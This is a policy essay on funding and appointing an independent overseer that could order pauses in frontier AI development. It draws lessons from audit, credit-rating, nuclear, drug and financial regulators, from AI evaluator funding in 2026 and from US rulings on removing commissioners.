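Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

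- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), where plants under the old rules paid about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

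Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% were within it in the back-checks. So about 29 readings in every 100 were false passes. Many of the invented figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

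The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to between five and six in every 100 readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that did not choose or pay them. The improvement therefore didn't come from honest firms signing up for the new scheme while dishonest ones stayed away.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the average difference also came from a few plants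 under the old rules with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much independent payment would achieve by itself. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one part would work alone. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor who faced checks but still needed clients would profit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself mattered, but this evidence comes from a comparison over time, not from the randomization. The money in the central pool also came from funds raised for the study, so no plant could threaten to withhold it.

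Gujarat's old pollution audit system had certification, rotation and penalties on paper, but auditors still filed false reports on a huge scale while the plants chose and paid them. This happened even though pollution is easier to check than the danger of an AI model, since a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. An AI overseer that relied on the same safeguards and was paid by the companies it oversees should expect the same pressure.

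Credit ratings provide a second test, with far more money and reputation at stake. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by the accounting scholars Jiang, Stanford and Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

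Other evidence suggests that some of the higher ratings were wrong. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that did great damage in the 2008 crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, but the agency sold the business-side team's opinion. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia, also in 2011, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers had more business to lose.

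One common explanation for rating agencies' switch to charging issuers is that photocopiers made ratings hard to sell, because one subscriber could copy them for everyone else. An overseer that publishes its findings has the same problem. Everyone benefits from knowing whether a pause trigger has been met, but nobody needs to pay to find out, so someone other than its readers has to fund the overseer.

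### Paying AI evaluators in 2026

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has the same basic structure as the old audits in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose and pays its evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that staff led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

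Anthropic acknowledged the weakness, writing that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it would pay directly because neither source existed yet. Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial independence from the company among the things an evaluator needs.

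Accenture was a major business partner of Anthropic well before it became an evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. TechInformed quotes the companies as saying that "tens of thousands of Accenture developers" would use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which made Accenture its largest deployment. Accenture therefore buys from Anthropic, helps other companies adopt its products and reports on whether they are safe. A finding that a Claude model had met a pause trigger would hurt Accenture's consulting business as well as Anthropic's business.

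Accenture's size is an advantage, because it took in about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. A contract worth $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue, and losing it would not threaten the firm's survival. A small evaluator with one big client would be in a much weaker position. But size did not keep Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, independent of its client Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron came to light. The partners who looked after Enron had far more to lose if it left than the firm as a whole did. At Accenture, the people to watch are likewise those whose bonuses and careers depend on the Anthropic account.

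Some evaluators think payment is right in principle. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and Apollo generally charges its clients a market price until the field has matured enough for other mechanisms. It turns down work if the pay depends on the result, and takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Payment lets an evaluator hire good people and stay in business without having to share a donor's opinions. Apollo's rule against pay that depends on results removes the crudest pressure, but not the hope of another contract, which gave auditors in Gujarat a reason to be lenient even when nobody had offered a bonus for a clean report.

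METR has accepted no money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Under its earlier, less strict policy, it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, several foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and Britain's AI Security Institute.

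METR uses large amounts of free tokens from AI developers, who measure use of their models in tokens. The free tokens are a payment in kind, and METR listed them among its conflicting incentives. They matter less than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, but it would struggle to do its research if a developer took them away. An overseer could avoid the problem by buying tokens at the public price or by relying on a law that requires developers to supply them.

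### Donors with a stake

Philanthropists can stop giving whenever they like, and many of those who support AI safety have firm views about whether AI development should slow down. Some may also hold stakes in AI companies. Bass (2026) alleged in a post on X that the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz holds a large amount of Anthropic stock and finances much of the AI safety field, and that METR therefore can't risk harming Anthropic.

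The public record supports only part of this. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that the investor Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round, and that Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had taken part. Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations as sources of support, but not Moskovitz's foundation. So two of METR's funders were backed or co-founded by people who invested in Anthropic. The 2021 investments don't show what any of the three men holds today, and the post offers no good evidence that a donor has ever influenced a METR finding.

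Bass goes much too far in calling METR part of Anthropic's payroll. METR has many donors, and some people who invested in AI companies would welcome a pause. But the allegation points to a gap in the usual rules. METR turns away money from a developer's employees, but its account of its funding mentions no such ban for a developer's shareholders, who could lose more from a pause than most employees. A donor-funded overseer could require large donors to disclose their holdings in frontier developers, and could cap the share of its budget that comes from donors with such holdings. Pooled charitable funds would have to disclose who funds them, or donors could easily avoid these rules. The overseer would also need separate rules for its members' personal shareholdings.

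Philanthropy has paid for most of the early work on evaluation and may be the only quick way to start an overseer. But a body that has to judge a pause lasting several years can't depend on grants that must be renewed every year, because even a donor with no shares in AI companies and no opinion on the pause can lose interest.

### Levies and the power over the rate

A levy prevents any one firm from choosing its overseer or bargaining over the price. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, has used one for more than two decades. The levy, called a support fee, came to $306 million for 2026. According to Thomson Reuters, listed companies paid $280.3 million of that and broker-dealers paid the rest. The audit firms that the board inspects therefore supply little of its money. An AI levy would have no similar third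 party to charge. Cloud companies come closest, but several of them own large stakes in the developers.

The levy protects the PCAOB from the firms that pay it, but not from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the board's budget and fee every year. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a process that took about ten months. The board sent an outline in March 2025, received guidance, submitted a preliminary budget, received comments on it in November and adopted a final version in December. The SEC approved the budget on 22 January 2026, three weeks into the year it covered.

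That budget was $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the pay of the board's chair by 52% and of its other members by 42%. In November the board adopted a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC approves it, the board's budget will have fallen by about an eighth in two years.

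The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended close control of the budget as a check on a powerful body. He said that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. That is a fair description, and someone accountable to voters should decide how heavy a tax may be. There is no sign that the SEC cut the budget to punish the board for a particular inspection. But a future commission could use the same procedure to do so, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a punitive cut from an ordinary one.

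Government finances can disrupt even an overseer funded by fees. According to the SEC order, the White House budget office applied an automatic federal spending cut to the PCAOB that held back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, although the money came from companies, not taxpayers. The government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 also delayed the SEC's comments on the budget.

Nuclear regulation shows how officials can put pressure on an agency through the price of its services. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a budget of $971.5 million for the 2026 financial year. The law exempted $152.1 million of that from recovery through fees, which left the industry to pay roughly $819 million. The agency bills applicants and operators for particular services, then charges annual fees to recover the rest (Federal Register, 2026). Its new hourly rates are $337 for most work and $154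 for certain work on advanced reactors, which Congress wants to encourage (American Nuclear Society, *NRC news*).

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) told the Senate that it was also setting fixed caps on its service fees, as a presidential order had directed, to make costs predictable and the agency more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* supported fee reform in general but recommended that the caps exclude any licensing decision that requires a final safety evaluation. The objection is sound, because the agency can't charge an applicant for more hours of checking once the bill reaches its cap. Difficult applications need the most scrutiny, so they become the most expensive for the agency to examine properly. An AI overseer that charged a capped fee for each evaluation would likewise have an incentive to stop checking once the bill reached the cap.

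The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the companies that pay it a more direct role. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it a fee for each major application, whether or not it approves the drug. The fee is about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating human medicines. The law that authorises the drug fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do in return for the money, chiefly make faster decisions. For most new drugs the goal is to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review.

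The deadlines helped patients get useful drugs sooner, but they may also have led to more approvals of unsafe drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the study doesn't show that a fee changed anyone's opinion of a drug. But it suggests that payers can influence an agency's judgement by bargaining over how long it may take, even if they never ask for a particular answer. Developers who helped to set an AI overseer's fees would probably ask for deadlines too.

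### Government money

Taxpayers could pay for the overseer, which would free it from the industry's money. It would then depend on a legislature that has many other uses for the money and might lose interest after a quiet year. Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the government's testing body CAISI, no more than $10 million for the 2024 financial year. That is at most a twentieth of the $200 million or more a year that Anthropic alone expects to spend on building evaluation capacity with Accenture.

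A large company can also lobby the legislature to keep its overseer underfunded. Until 2008 a small federal agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, supervised two giant mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The companies paid for the agency, but Congress had to approve its budget every year. In 2006 the agency reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had worked to keep it short of money and dependent on the annual vote, and had sought a clause in a spending bill that would cut its funds until its director left. The agency was not a neutral source, since it was describing a campaign against itself. But when Congress replaced it in 2008, it let the new regulator charge the companies without an annual vote.

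This is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI, where a few rich companies would face one small overseer. It also shows that a levy offers little protection if the money has to be approved by a vote each year.

Permanent funding has its own weak points. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap set by law. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, who wanted a much smaller bureau, declined to request the next payment. In July Congress lowered the cap by almost half. No funding rule can protect an overseer from a legislature determined to weaken it or from a leader who doesn't want the money, but a good rule can make such an attack slow and public.

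### An endowed trust

An irrevocable trust separates an overseer from its funder most completely, because the donor can't take the money back. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, set up such a trust with $130 million to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta could not stop the board's salaries in response to a ruling it disliked.

However, the trust was meant to spend its capital, unlike a typical endowment. Facebook expected the first $130 million to last about six years, and in 2022, less than three years later, Meta added $150 million. A board that will need more money from the company it judges has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the next request is several years away. This pressure is weaker than under an annual contract, but it grows as the fund runs down.

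An overseer that costs $200 million a year would need a permanent endowment of $5 billion, if trustees can safely spend 4% of it each year. A fund meant to last ten years would need about $1.7 billion, assuming it earns 3% a year after inflation. The companies could afford either sum, but they might reasonably ask why they should give so much to a body that hasn't yet made a decision.

The trustees would also have to choose where to invest the money. An ordinary share index fund has large holdings in chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers, whose shares could all fall sharply if the overseer declared that a trigger had been met. The overseer would then lose money because of its own decision. Government bonds would avoid this, but they return less, so the endowment would have to be larger.

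### A levy on five developers

AI companies could begin by paying into a voluntary pool. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them between companies and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together.

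The fund would solve the worst problem seen in Gujarat, since a company could no longer pick its own assessor. But capital spending is an awkward base for the charge. Some developers rent most of their computing power, so much of the spending on their models appears in a cloud company's accounts. A company that disliked an assessment could also leave a voluntary fund, so contributions to an overseer of pauses have to be compulsory.

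Suppose that a law creates an overseer with a budget of $200 million a year and divides the cost among five developers. The last column of the table gives the charges if the largest developer pays nothing and the others have to cover the gap in proportion to their shares:

| Developer | Share | Annual charge | Charge if A does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | $70 million | none |
| B | 25% | $50 million | $76.9 million |
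| C | 20% | $40 million | $61.5 million |
| D | 12% | $24 million | $36.9 million |
| E | 8% | $16 million | $24.6 million |

If developer A has revenue of $50 billion a year, its $70 million charge is 0.14% of that, or about twelve hours' revenue, which A would hardly notice. The same $70 million is 35% of the overseer's budget, so the overseer would certainly notice losing it. At the PCAOB, staff account for about 75% of spending. If the same were true of the overseer, it would spend $150 million on staff and $50 million on everything else, so even if it stopped all its other spending, it would still have to cut $20 million from its payroll.

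A would therefore withhold the money to gain leverage rather than to save $70 million. If releasing a model a few months earlier is worth even 1% of a year's revenue to A, that is $500 million, about seven times its annual charge. The overseer's staff would know this too, and would think about their jobs before ruling against A even if A never threatened to withhold the money.

Making the other four cover the gap would keep the overseer running and give them a reason to demand that A pay. But B's bill would rise by more than half because of a dispute it had no part in, and E might struggle to pay an extra $8.6 million. It would be better to make refusing to pay useless. The law could require payment in advance, treat the charge as a debt to the government instead of to the overseer, and let a developer contest its bill only after paying it. It could also bar a developer in arrears from starting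 a new training run above a set size, much as the PCAOB's rules bar an auditor from giving a clean opinion to a company whose support fee is overdue.

Court cases take time, so the overseer also needs a reserve. A reserve equal to six months of spending, $100 million in this example, would cover A's missing $70 million a year for about seventeen months.

The law should fix the total budget first and then divide it among the five companies. If the law set a permanent rate of 0.14% of revenue, the overseer would earn more when the industry grew and less when the overseer ordered a pause. A pause that reduced the companies' combined revenue by 20% would cost the overseer $40 million, just when it had the most work to do. Fees for each evaluation would have the same effect, because a paused developer submits fewer models. The overseer also shouldn't keep the fines it collects, so that nobody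 can say it found a violation because it needed the money. Congress took this precaution with the PCAOB, whose fines pay for accounting scholarships.

The legislature could decide on the $200 million, approving a budget for five years at a time after the overseer has published its estimate and the developers have commented on it. Developers shouldn't negotiate the amount with the overseer, as drug companies do with the FDA, and the overseer shouldn't be free to tax the industry as it likes. Any change would take effect only in the next five-year period, too late to punish a decision that had just been made. If the legislature failed to agree on a new budget in time, the old one would continue, adjusted for inflation. A developer that wanted to weaken the overseer would then gain nothing from delay, and its lobbyists would have to persuade a majority to vote openly for a cut.

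## Appointing and removing its members

A secure budget is little help to members who can be fired for an unwelcome finding. Their jobs are now hard to protect in the United States because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of a powerful federal commission without giving a reason. The ruling almost certainly covers any federal body that could order a developer to pause.

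### Nomination, terms and dismissal

Whoever nominates the members has influence even if someone else appoints them, because the appointing body can only choose from the nominees. A developer could nominate capable people who already thought its models were safe, and would then not need to pressure them later. A government could do the same. An open call for applications widens the field, though someone still has to choose among the applicants. Sitting members can also pick their own successors, which keeps companies and politicians out of the process but tends to preserve any outlook the first members shared.

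Requiring a second body to confirm appointees forces the appointing body to find candidates whom the second body can accept. For example, the US president nominates the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Senate has to confirm them. The check is weak when one party controls both the presidency and the Senate, and it can leave seats empty for months when different parties control them.

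Members with fixed terms know when their jobs will end. If the terms are staggered, so that they end in different years, no government can replace everyone at once by waiting for a single date. If a body has *n* seats and evenly staggered terms of *T* years, about 4*n*/*T* seats fall vacant during a four-year presidency. According to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), NRC commissioners serve five years and one term ends every 30 June, so a president fills four of the five seats in four years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, also has five members, but they serve seven years, so a president fills about three seats. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve 14 years, so a president can normally expect to fill two.

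An AI overseer with five members would need ten-year terms to keep a president from filling a majority of its seats in four years. But someone appointed in 2016 for knowing AI would have had to relearn most of the field by now. Shorter, renewable terms would keep members' expertise more current, but members who hope for a second term have a reason to please whoever grants it. Long single terms, with technical staff who turn over faster, seem the less bad option.

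A panel made up only of AI researchers would understand the tests but would be prone to the kind of shared outlook that affected bank regulators before 2008. Security specialists, statisticians and people who have investigated accidents in other industries would be less likely to go along with that outlook. To limit partisanship, American commissions also cap the number of members from one party, and at the NRC the cap is three of the five commissioners.

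These rules fail if someone can dismiss a member mid-term without giving a reason, as removal at will allows. Under for-cause removal, the law lists the acceptable grounds, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A president who dislikes a member's conclusions then has to show one of these grounds or wait for the term to end.

### What remains of for-cause protection in the United States

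For about ninety years, American law let Congress protect commissioners in this way. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the listed failings. Slaughter sued, and a federal court ordered the government to reinstate her because a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld the same clause.

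In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises that power whenever it enforces a law against private parties. The FTC's executive powers included making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies in federal court. Ordering a halt to a training run would surely be an exercise of executive power too.

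Roberts left more room for bodies that only gather information. He cited an earlier decision that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Congress could therefore try to protect from removal the members of an overseer that tests models, investigates incidents and reports what it finds, but that overseer would have to give up the power to order a pause.

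A law probably would not avoid this choice by making the pause automatic and leaving the overseer only to certify that the trigger had been met. In 1985 Congress told the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office, to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Supreme Court held the following year, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, that this was executive work, because the official had to interpret the law and his conclusions bound the president. A finding that set off a pause would bind a developer in much the same way.

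The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court left in office a governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads this as upholding the governors' protection. The National Constitution Center calls the ruling narrow and based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. An AI overseer would gain little under either reading, because the Court ties the Federal Reserve's special status to a tradition of national banks that began in 1791.

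A failed attempt to protect members from removal could also do harm. Roberts noted that when the Court finds such a protection invalid, it has usually struck out that clause and left the rest of the statute in force. A law meant to give strong powers to experts who are secure in their posts could therefore give those powers to the president, who might use them to punish a disfavoured company. If legislators would rather have no overseer than one the president controls, they should write into the law that its powers lapse if its members lose their protection.

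The Congressional Research Service says Congress can still require Senate confirmation, set a quorum (the number of members who must be present before a body can act), or require more than a simple majority. A quorum would be dangerous if development stops only when the overseer acts, because a president could disable the overseer by dismissing members and leaving their seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

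A supermajority rule would work better if it applied only to ending a pause. Suppose an overseer has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and two members can start a pause but four must agree to lift it. A president who dismissed both members from outside the governing party would have only three votes left, too few to lift the pause. The president could fill the empty seats with compliant members of another party, but only if the Senate agreed. The rule does much less to protect members' ability to start a pause, since a president could dismiss those who seemed likely to call for one.

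*Slaughter* concerns the federal president's powers, so a state could still try to protect its overseer's members under its own constitution. Developers could also set up a private overseer by contract, and no president could dismiss its members. Merely calling a federal overseer private would not protect its members, as the history of the audit regulator shows.

### Two American boards that changed hands

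President Trump fired a member of the NRC a year before the ruling. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that the White House sent Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chair, a brief email on 13 June 2025 ending his appointment immediately. The email gave no reason, although his term ran until 2029 and the law named the same three grounds for removal as the FTC's. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations do better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction".

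Hanson was the first commissioner fired since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, and he called the dismissal contrary to law. Morgan Lewis reports that he did not challenge it. After *Slaughter*, a challenge would probably fail.

After the dismissal, Hanson's seat went to Ho Nieh, a Republican, in December 2025. That appointment and another new one gave Republicans a three-to-two majority. If Hanson had stayed, Democrats would have kept their majority until at least the middle of 2027, when the next Democratic term was due to end. Staggered terms are supposed to slow this kind of change, but dismissing Hanson by email was enough to get around them.

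The new member, Nieh, had more to recommend him than loyalty. He had run the NRC's reactor office before working for a utility, and some Democrats supported his nomination. *Trump replaces NRC chair as he remakes agency* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse describing him as "someone committed to the integrity of the NRC". The existing Republican chair, David Wright, had also shown independence. He told lawmakers in September 2025 that he had pushed back when a lawyer from the Department of Energy suggested that the NRC would "rubber-stamp" some of the government's nuclear work. Trump replaced him as chair with Nieh the following January. The pushback may not have been the reason, since observers had long expected the change, but choosing the chair is another way to influence a commission without dismissing anyone.

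The PCAOB, the audit regulator, shows the longer-term effects of removal at will. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, and the SEC appoints its five members to staggered five-year terms. Congress had let the SEC remove them only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* (2025) counts three overhauls of the board in under ten years. In 2017 the SEC's chair under Trump installed five new members as terms expired. In 2021 his successor under President Biden fired the board's chair and told the others to reapply for their seats. The board's next chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift* (Ho, 2025) reports that the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, announced that he had accepted her "offer to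 resign". Williams said that Atkins had asked her to resign.

In January 2026 the SEC named a retired partner of the audit firm EY as chair of the PCAOB, along with three other new members. Two of the old members were to leave before their terms ended (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The last of the new members took office on 10 August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*), leaving only one of the five people who had sat on the board at the start of July 2025. Later in August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

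Each new board changed how strictly it policed auditors. Enforcement penalties shrank under the board installed in 2017 and grew under Williams, who also pushed through a record seven updates to standards in three years. Both boards worked under the same statute and were chosen by appointees of elected presidents. But Jack Ciesielski, an accounting analyst, asked how a body could build institutional memory with "amnesia every four years". A developer facing an AI overseer like this could reasonably decide to wait for the next election instead of preparing for a pause.

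### Panels that draw on many countries

The European Union has the closest existing equivalent of a body that declares a trigger met. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), experts apply through an open call, and the Commission appoints up to 60 for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country and each of the EU's partners in the European Economic Area gets one to three members if enough qualified people apply. These countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel, which leaves at most 12 of 60 seats for experts from elsewhere, including the United States, Britain and China.

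The independence test rules out anyone who, during the term, works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their judgement. Members must also declare other interests, including relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. At least half the members plus one must agree, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take other measures. The panel cannot compel it to act, and the office may close the alert without doing anything. The two weeks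 start only when the office considers the alert complete, and it may ask for more information first.

The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, and the regulation does not list an unwelcome opinion as a ground for dismissal. But the members' terms all end at the same time (mid-2028 for the first panel), and the Commission decides whom to reappoint. It could replace every critic at that point without dismissing anyone. Staggered terms and a different appointing body would better protect the panel's independence.

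Slow appointments can also weaken a panel. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before the Commission's full powers over general-purpose models began. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the 60 experts until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel therefore could not send alerts for ten months of that year. It has since taken up the right subjects, and the Commission lists a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping control, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement.

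The United Nations spreads the power to appoint more widely. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

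The United States and Paraguay voted against the list but could not block it. No European or American appointment procedure offers that much protection from a single government. However, the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it has no remit over military AI. The United States, home to most frontier developers, can ignore it. Governments have less reason to fight over who sits on a panel with so little power.

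Governments play a much larger part in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research. Governments and accredited organisations nominate authors, and a bureau elected by governments selects them. Governments then approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line. They can't rewrite the underlying chapters, and the summary must be consistent with them. In 2014, however, governments cut figures from one summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the analysis remained in the full report, which far fewer politicians read.

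Companies have also tried to influence who leads the panel. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the panel's chairman, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, could be replaced at the request of the United States. The following year the US government supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. The memo may not have decided the vote, since many developing countries had their own reasons to want a chairman from the developing world.

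Under the climate panel's procedure, governments approve every line of a summary, so they can't easily disown it later. This is very useful for reports that appear every few years and try to establish what everyone accepts. For a pause, the same procedure would let any government that hosts a developer try to block or dilute the finding, and the negotiation might take longer than the training run. Governments could instead agree on the wording of the trigger line by line, then leave the experts to apply it.

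### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Developers can also build an overseer into their own structure. Anthropic did this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose terms it described in 2023. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors, now a majority of the board, but they cannot own other shares in the company. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms, in consultation with the company.

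The trustees' power to choose directors matters because the board can replace the chief executive, but it is poorly suited to imposing a pause. The trustees don't decide whether a model has met a trigger, and they can't order anyone to stop training. They would have to persuade the directors, or elect new ones who would then have to overrule the managers, and the model might be finished by then. Trustees also serve only one-year terms, so one who annoyed colleagues could be gone within months without anyone having to give a reason.

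The rules for amending the trust are its weakest point. The trustees and the board can make most changes by agreement, but the 2023 terms also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained that the experimental arrangement might need correcting, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew. This is a sensible precaution for a company trying a new form of governance, but for an overseer of pauses it has the same flaw as Anthropic's old promise to stop training, because the people who would lose money in a pause could, with enough votes, change the rules.

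### The democratic objection

Some people object to insulating experts at all. Roberts wrote that when officials answer to the president, voters know whom to credit or vote out for the results. If five tenured experts wrongly halted the country's most valuable companies, voters could not vote anyone out for it. Roberts also argued that officials shielded from the president often become more subservient to Congress, so they remain under political influence.

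The objection is serious for an AI overseer. A pause could cost investors enormous sums, delay useful medicines and affect the balance of power between the United States and China. Experts in testing models have no special authority to weigh these effects against the risk of catastrophe. Elected legislators can do most of that weighing when they write the trigger for a pause, and leave the experts to judge whether it has been met. But a vague trigger would leave the political choice to the experts.

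Presidential control also makes officials less directly accountable to voters than Roberts suggests. Voters choose a president every four years on many issues, and few will change their vote over the dismissal of a safety official. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, traced independent agencies to the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Elected Congresses kept creating them for more than a century, so insulating officials from the president can itself be a democratic choice.

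The best evidence on whether protecting officials from political pressure improves their decisions comes from central banks. In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the legal independence of central banks with inflation in dozens of countries. In industrial countries, inflation was lower where legal protection was stronger. In developing countries, inflation had no visible link to legal protection, but it was higher where governments replaced the bank's governor more often. These are correlations, and public dislike of inflation may explain both the protection and the stable prices. The results still suggest that a designer should care more about whether governments respect the protection than about how it is worded. An AI overseer would find it harder than a central bank to earn that respect, because it has no measure like the inflation rate to show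 that it is doing its job.

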